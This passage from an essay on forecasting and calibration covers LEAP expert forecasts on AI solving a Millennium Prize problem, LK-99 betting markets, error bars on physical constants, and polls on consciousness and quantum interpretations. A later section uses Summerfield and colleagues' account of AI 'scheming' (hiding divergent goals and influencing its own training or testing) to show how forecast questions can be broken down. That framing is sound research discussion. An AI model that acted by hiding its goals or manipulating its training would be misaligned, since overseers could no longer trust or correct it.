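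The forecasts all date from 2022, so they can't show whether participants would have corrected themselves before the results came in. The LEAP panel, which started in 2025, is a better source of evidence on this.

### AI and the Millennium Prize

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. Only one had been solved by the summer of 2025, when the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" another. The survey ran from 18 August to 15 September and included 277 experts (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The table shows the experts' answers, taken from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), beside those of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who co-wrote that report.

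| By the end of | Lower quartile of experts | Median expert | Upper quartile | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 80% |

Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers to the experts'.

Less than a year after the survey closed, an AI system solved one of the problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. If the median expert's 10% probability were spread evenly over the months to the end of 2027, between 4% and 5% would fall in the first year.

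That makes the forecast look poor, but the question settles as "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that humans have found one and testify to substantial help from AI.

In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland explains that he took this to mean that the Clay Mathematics Institute must have applied its own prize rules. Those rules, as given in Clay Mathematics Institute (2022), require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. He therefore gave 2027 a probability of only 2%, whatever AI might do. On this reading he was right, because even if OpenAI's release counted as qualifying publication, the two-year wait would not end until September 2028. Mayland says that the one earlier prize took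 seven years, and a delay that long would make the answer for 2030 "no" as well.

On a looser reading, the institute only has to report that a solution exists, and it has nearly done so. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says the problem has "apparently been settled". The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement of a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of enormous historic significance, but adds that the "unhurried nature of the evaluation process remains valuable".

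If the 2027 question settles as "yes", the median expert's forecast of 10% will receive a squared-error penalty of 0.81 and Mayland's 2% will receive 0.96. If it settles as "no", the penalties will be 0.01 and less than 0.001. Because the penalties depend mostly on the outcome, the 2027 forecasts are nearly useless as a measure of how well anyone understood AI.

The 2040 forecasts are more informative, because a two-year wait hardly matters over fifteen years. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less, and most of that doubt must have been about AI or about the problems themselves. One panellist, for example, thought the chance that any of the conjectures could be solved at all was at most about 60%. The median of 60% is harder to fault, because a calibrated forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance by 2040 should sometimes see it happen in the first year.

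Some of the low forecasts rested on a claim about model cognition. A mathematician on the panel wrote that the "pattern matching paradigm" of current AI did not seem to extend to deep creativity. The proof counts against the forecast but doesn't settle the claim. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), as many as 10,000 agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours. A determined sceptic could say that they recombined known techniques on an enormous scale. It would have helped to ask the panellists in 2025 what they would think of the pattern-matching claim if an AI system solved one of these problems.

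### Did anyone see it coming?

There is little sign that forecasts caught up before September 2026. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) opened in October 2024 and at some later point had a median forecast of December 2035, with 26.5% probability on dates before 2030. Only 17 people had forecast, and the question is stricter than LEAP's because it requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. People may also dispute what counts as "independently". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its effort only after receiving information about closely related work that he and Levent Alpöge had done with AI tools. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its public release.

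OpenAI set its model to work on all six remaining problems on 1 September, after rumours that two had been solved. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer. Even with inside information, the developers apparently did not have high credences in a solution a week before the announcement.

The best early signal came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and that the world would see the solution within 12 to 18 months. A competitor solved it first, 20 months after his statement. LEAP panellists with high forecasts often cited the statement, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed such claims from companies. Mayland called it the biggest influence on his forecast. Ignoring company leaders entirely was a mistake here, but one roughly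 correct prediction is little reason to trust them in general.

LEAP's experts became somewhat more bullish on other questions. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely have the impact of a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. But their forecasts still lagged behind AI progress. In the spring survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

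### Markets on a superconductor

In July 2023 a South Korean team claimed that a material called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Attempts to reproduce the result had failed within weeks.

Prices on the real-money markets Polymarket and Kalshi reached the 40s to 50s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023). By the end of August they had fallen to between 5% and 10%. The Polymarket contract required at least two replications by independent researchers before the end of 2023, according to a page of notes titled *Polymarket*. A price of 45% would earn a Brier score of about 0.20. Someone who said 5% because no earlier claim of this kind had held up would have scored 0.0025.

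A trader who believed in that 5% could have bet against LK-99 at 55 cents for an expected return of 73% in about five months, so the wait for payment is a poor explanation for the price. Astral Codex Ten suggests that informed traders bet too little to outweigh people who wanted the exciting claim to be true or had spent too long on social media. The blogger made only $30 himself. Physicists were reportedly much more sceptical than the markets, but the evidence for this is the opinion of some physicists the blogger knew. A quick survey of fifty specialists in the first week would have been useful.

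Wording explains part of the spread between sites. At the end of July, Metaculus gave a much lower probability than two other markets. Astral Codex Ten's *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck* attributes this to Metaculus asking about the first replication attempt, while the others asked about any attempt. This difference in wording can change the probability a lot even if the claim is false, because hurried laboratories make mistakes. If each of ten attempts has an independent 10% chance of seeming to succeed, there is a 65% chance that at least one does and a 26% chance that at least two do.

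The last forecast displayed on Metaculus' *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023) was 10%, from 417 forecasters. On Metaculus' *Will any peer-reviewed replication attempt before 2025 confirm the discovery* (2023), it was 0.1%, from 489. The second number is less impressive than it looks, because that question stayed open for 17 months and the excitement lasted about one month. A forecaster who said 30% for the first month and 1% for the other 16 would have an average Brier score of 0.005 over the whole period, but 0.09 over the first month, when the forecast might have been useful.

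The betting markets recorded their prices before the dispute was settled, but at their peak those prices were much less accurate than a simple default forecast. They fell as replications failed, not earlier. The markets did at least move quickly, whereas an annual survey would have missed the whole dispute.

### Error bars on physical constants

Physicists have published something close to credences for more than a century. A measurement with an error bar implies a probability that the true value lies within a certain range, and later, more precise measurements show whether it does.

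Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements and recommended values with later ones in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986). They found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge recommended 299,776 ± 4 kilometres per second for the speed of light. The modern value is 299,792, so he was off by about four times his stated error.

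Birge was summarising the best experiments of his day, and several of them agreed, but experiments can share a flaw, just as experts can. The experimenters were also careful people measuring a well-defined quantity, with a long tradition of error analysis behind them. Researchers judging whether a model is introspective have neither a well-defined quantity nor such a tradition, so I expect their ranges to be too narrow as well.

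### Disputes that stayed open

Some disputes continue even after a large experiment. In the Cogitate project, supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed in advance on what each theory predicted, and independent teams then tested the predictions on 256 people. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, conflicted with predictions from both theories. Integrated information theory had predicted sustained synchronisation between areas at the back of the brain, which the teams did not find. Global workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared, which was largely missing.

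Supporters of both theories went on defending them. Some may still have become less confident, because someone who goes from 95% to 70% is still a supporter. The predictions were yes-or-no, without probabilities, so we can't use the project to score anyone's credences. Asking each side beforehand how confident it would be in its theory after each possible result would have taken almost no effort compared with scanning 256 people.

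Physicists have disagreed for much longer about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, and have repeatedly polled one another on the question. The many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe, got 17% of the votes at a 1997 workshop, 18% at a 2011 conference and 15% in a *Nature* survey in 2025. The traditional Copenhagen interpretation got 27%, 42% and 36%. The first two polls had only 48 and 33 participants, and all three sampled different people, so these changes are weak evidence that opinion shifted.

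These polls report shares of people, not credences, and nobody can say which camp was right. The lack of movement is not a failure of the polls, because the leading interpretations mostly predict the same experimental results, so there has been little evidence to change anyone's mind. If credences in "this model is introspective in the strong sense" stay flat for ten years, the reason may be the same.

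### What a record would have shown about ape language

There are no recorded probabilities from the ape-language studies of the 1960s and 1970s, so they can't show how well experts followed that dispute. They can still help in working out what a record should contain. Summerfield and colleagues compare them with today's research on AI "scheming", in which a system hides its own goals.

In early studies of ape language, the chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". In 1978 Francine Patterson, who had taught more than 1,000 signs to the gorilla Koko, declared that language was "no longer the exclusive domain of man". If a survey had asked researchers a single question each year, whether apes can learn language, it might have recorded only growing confidence until Terrace published his results, and funders could have learned the same thing from the newspapers.

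Narrower questions might have done better. Organisers could have asked what share of a chimpanzee's signs would follow a cue from the trainer if somebody filmed every session, or whether longer strings of signs would show any grammar. Terrace's chimpanzee, Nim, once produced 16 signs in a row, mostly repetitions of "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you", as one would expect from an animal that signs until it gets the orange. A researcher who gave low odds to frequent cueing and to a lack of grammar would have had to explain the miss. One who had only claimed that chimpanzees can learn over a hundred signs would have kept a good score, because that was true.

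The answers would also have depended on whom the organisers asked. Washoe's trainers raised her like a child, and Patterson called herself Koko's "mother". Terrace had once hoped to take Nim to the African jungle as an interpreter, so his later change of mind shows that an enthusiast can be persuaded. But he changed his mind because he had collected the decisive evidence himself, which was too late to count as tracking the dispute before it was settled.

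For scheming, Summerfield and colleagues list four claims that the word may include. The system has goals that diverge from people's. It tends to pursue them without instruction. It knows that they diverge and hides them. And it knows that it is an AI system in training or testing, and may try to influence that process. Suppose a researcher gives the first claim 90%, the second 70% if the first is true, the third 40% if the first two are, and the fourth 60% if all the others are. Her credence that a system has divergent goals and pursues them is

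0.9 × 0.7 = 63%

and her credence in the whole list is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 15%

If a survey asked only whether the system schemes, it could record either number. With four separate answers, a new experiment on concealment would show up in the 40%, the answer it bears on.

The comparison with apes can't show whether the claims about scheming are true, and Summerfield and colleagues don't use it to dismiss them. They chose a case in which the enthusiasts were wrong. Someone who chose continental drift would draw the opposite lesson, because Wegener was right that the continents move.

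### Which disputes get settled

The same problem affects every case with a known answer, because disputes get settled when there is a decisive test. Laboratories could make LK-99 and measure it, a computer could check the proof about fluid motion, and better instruments could measure the speed of light again. A good record on such questions may be weak evidence of how well experts and markets judge disputes where no such test exists.

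Suppose a field has 100 disputes, 40 of them get settled, and the majority turns out to be right in 32 of those, or 80%. The majority could be right in all of the other 60 or in none of them, so its success rate over the whole field could be anywhere from 32% to 92%. The 80% figure can't narrow that range without an assumption about how settled and unsettled disputes differ. They probably do differ, since evidence good enough to settle a dispute also tends to help people forecast it.

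Deadlines create a further bias. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can settle as "yes" at any time, but as "no" only in 2040. Suppose 100 such questions each have a well-calibrated credence of 60%, and six of the events happen by the end of 2026. A reader who scores only the settled questions will find that every event given 60% happened, and conclude that forecasters were far too cautious. The tournament's Olympiad question has this problem. Participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold, so if AI had not yet done so, the question would still be open and would not be among the 38. Forecasters probably did underestimate AI, but testing this fairly requires waiting for the deadline or comparing questions that all close on the same date.

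Organisers of a record on model cognition could make its Brier scores less misleading by publishing the number of unsettled claims next to each score. They could also ask panellists at the start how likely each claim is to be settled within, say, three years. If the settled claims are mostly those on which everyone was already near 5% or 95%, readers will know that the panel's score mainly reflects easy claims. The proposed three-answer test on Qwen3-235B would be settled the day the result came in, whereas the claim that the model is introspective in the strong sense would remain unsettled, perhaps for as long as the interpretation of quantum mechanics has.
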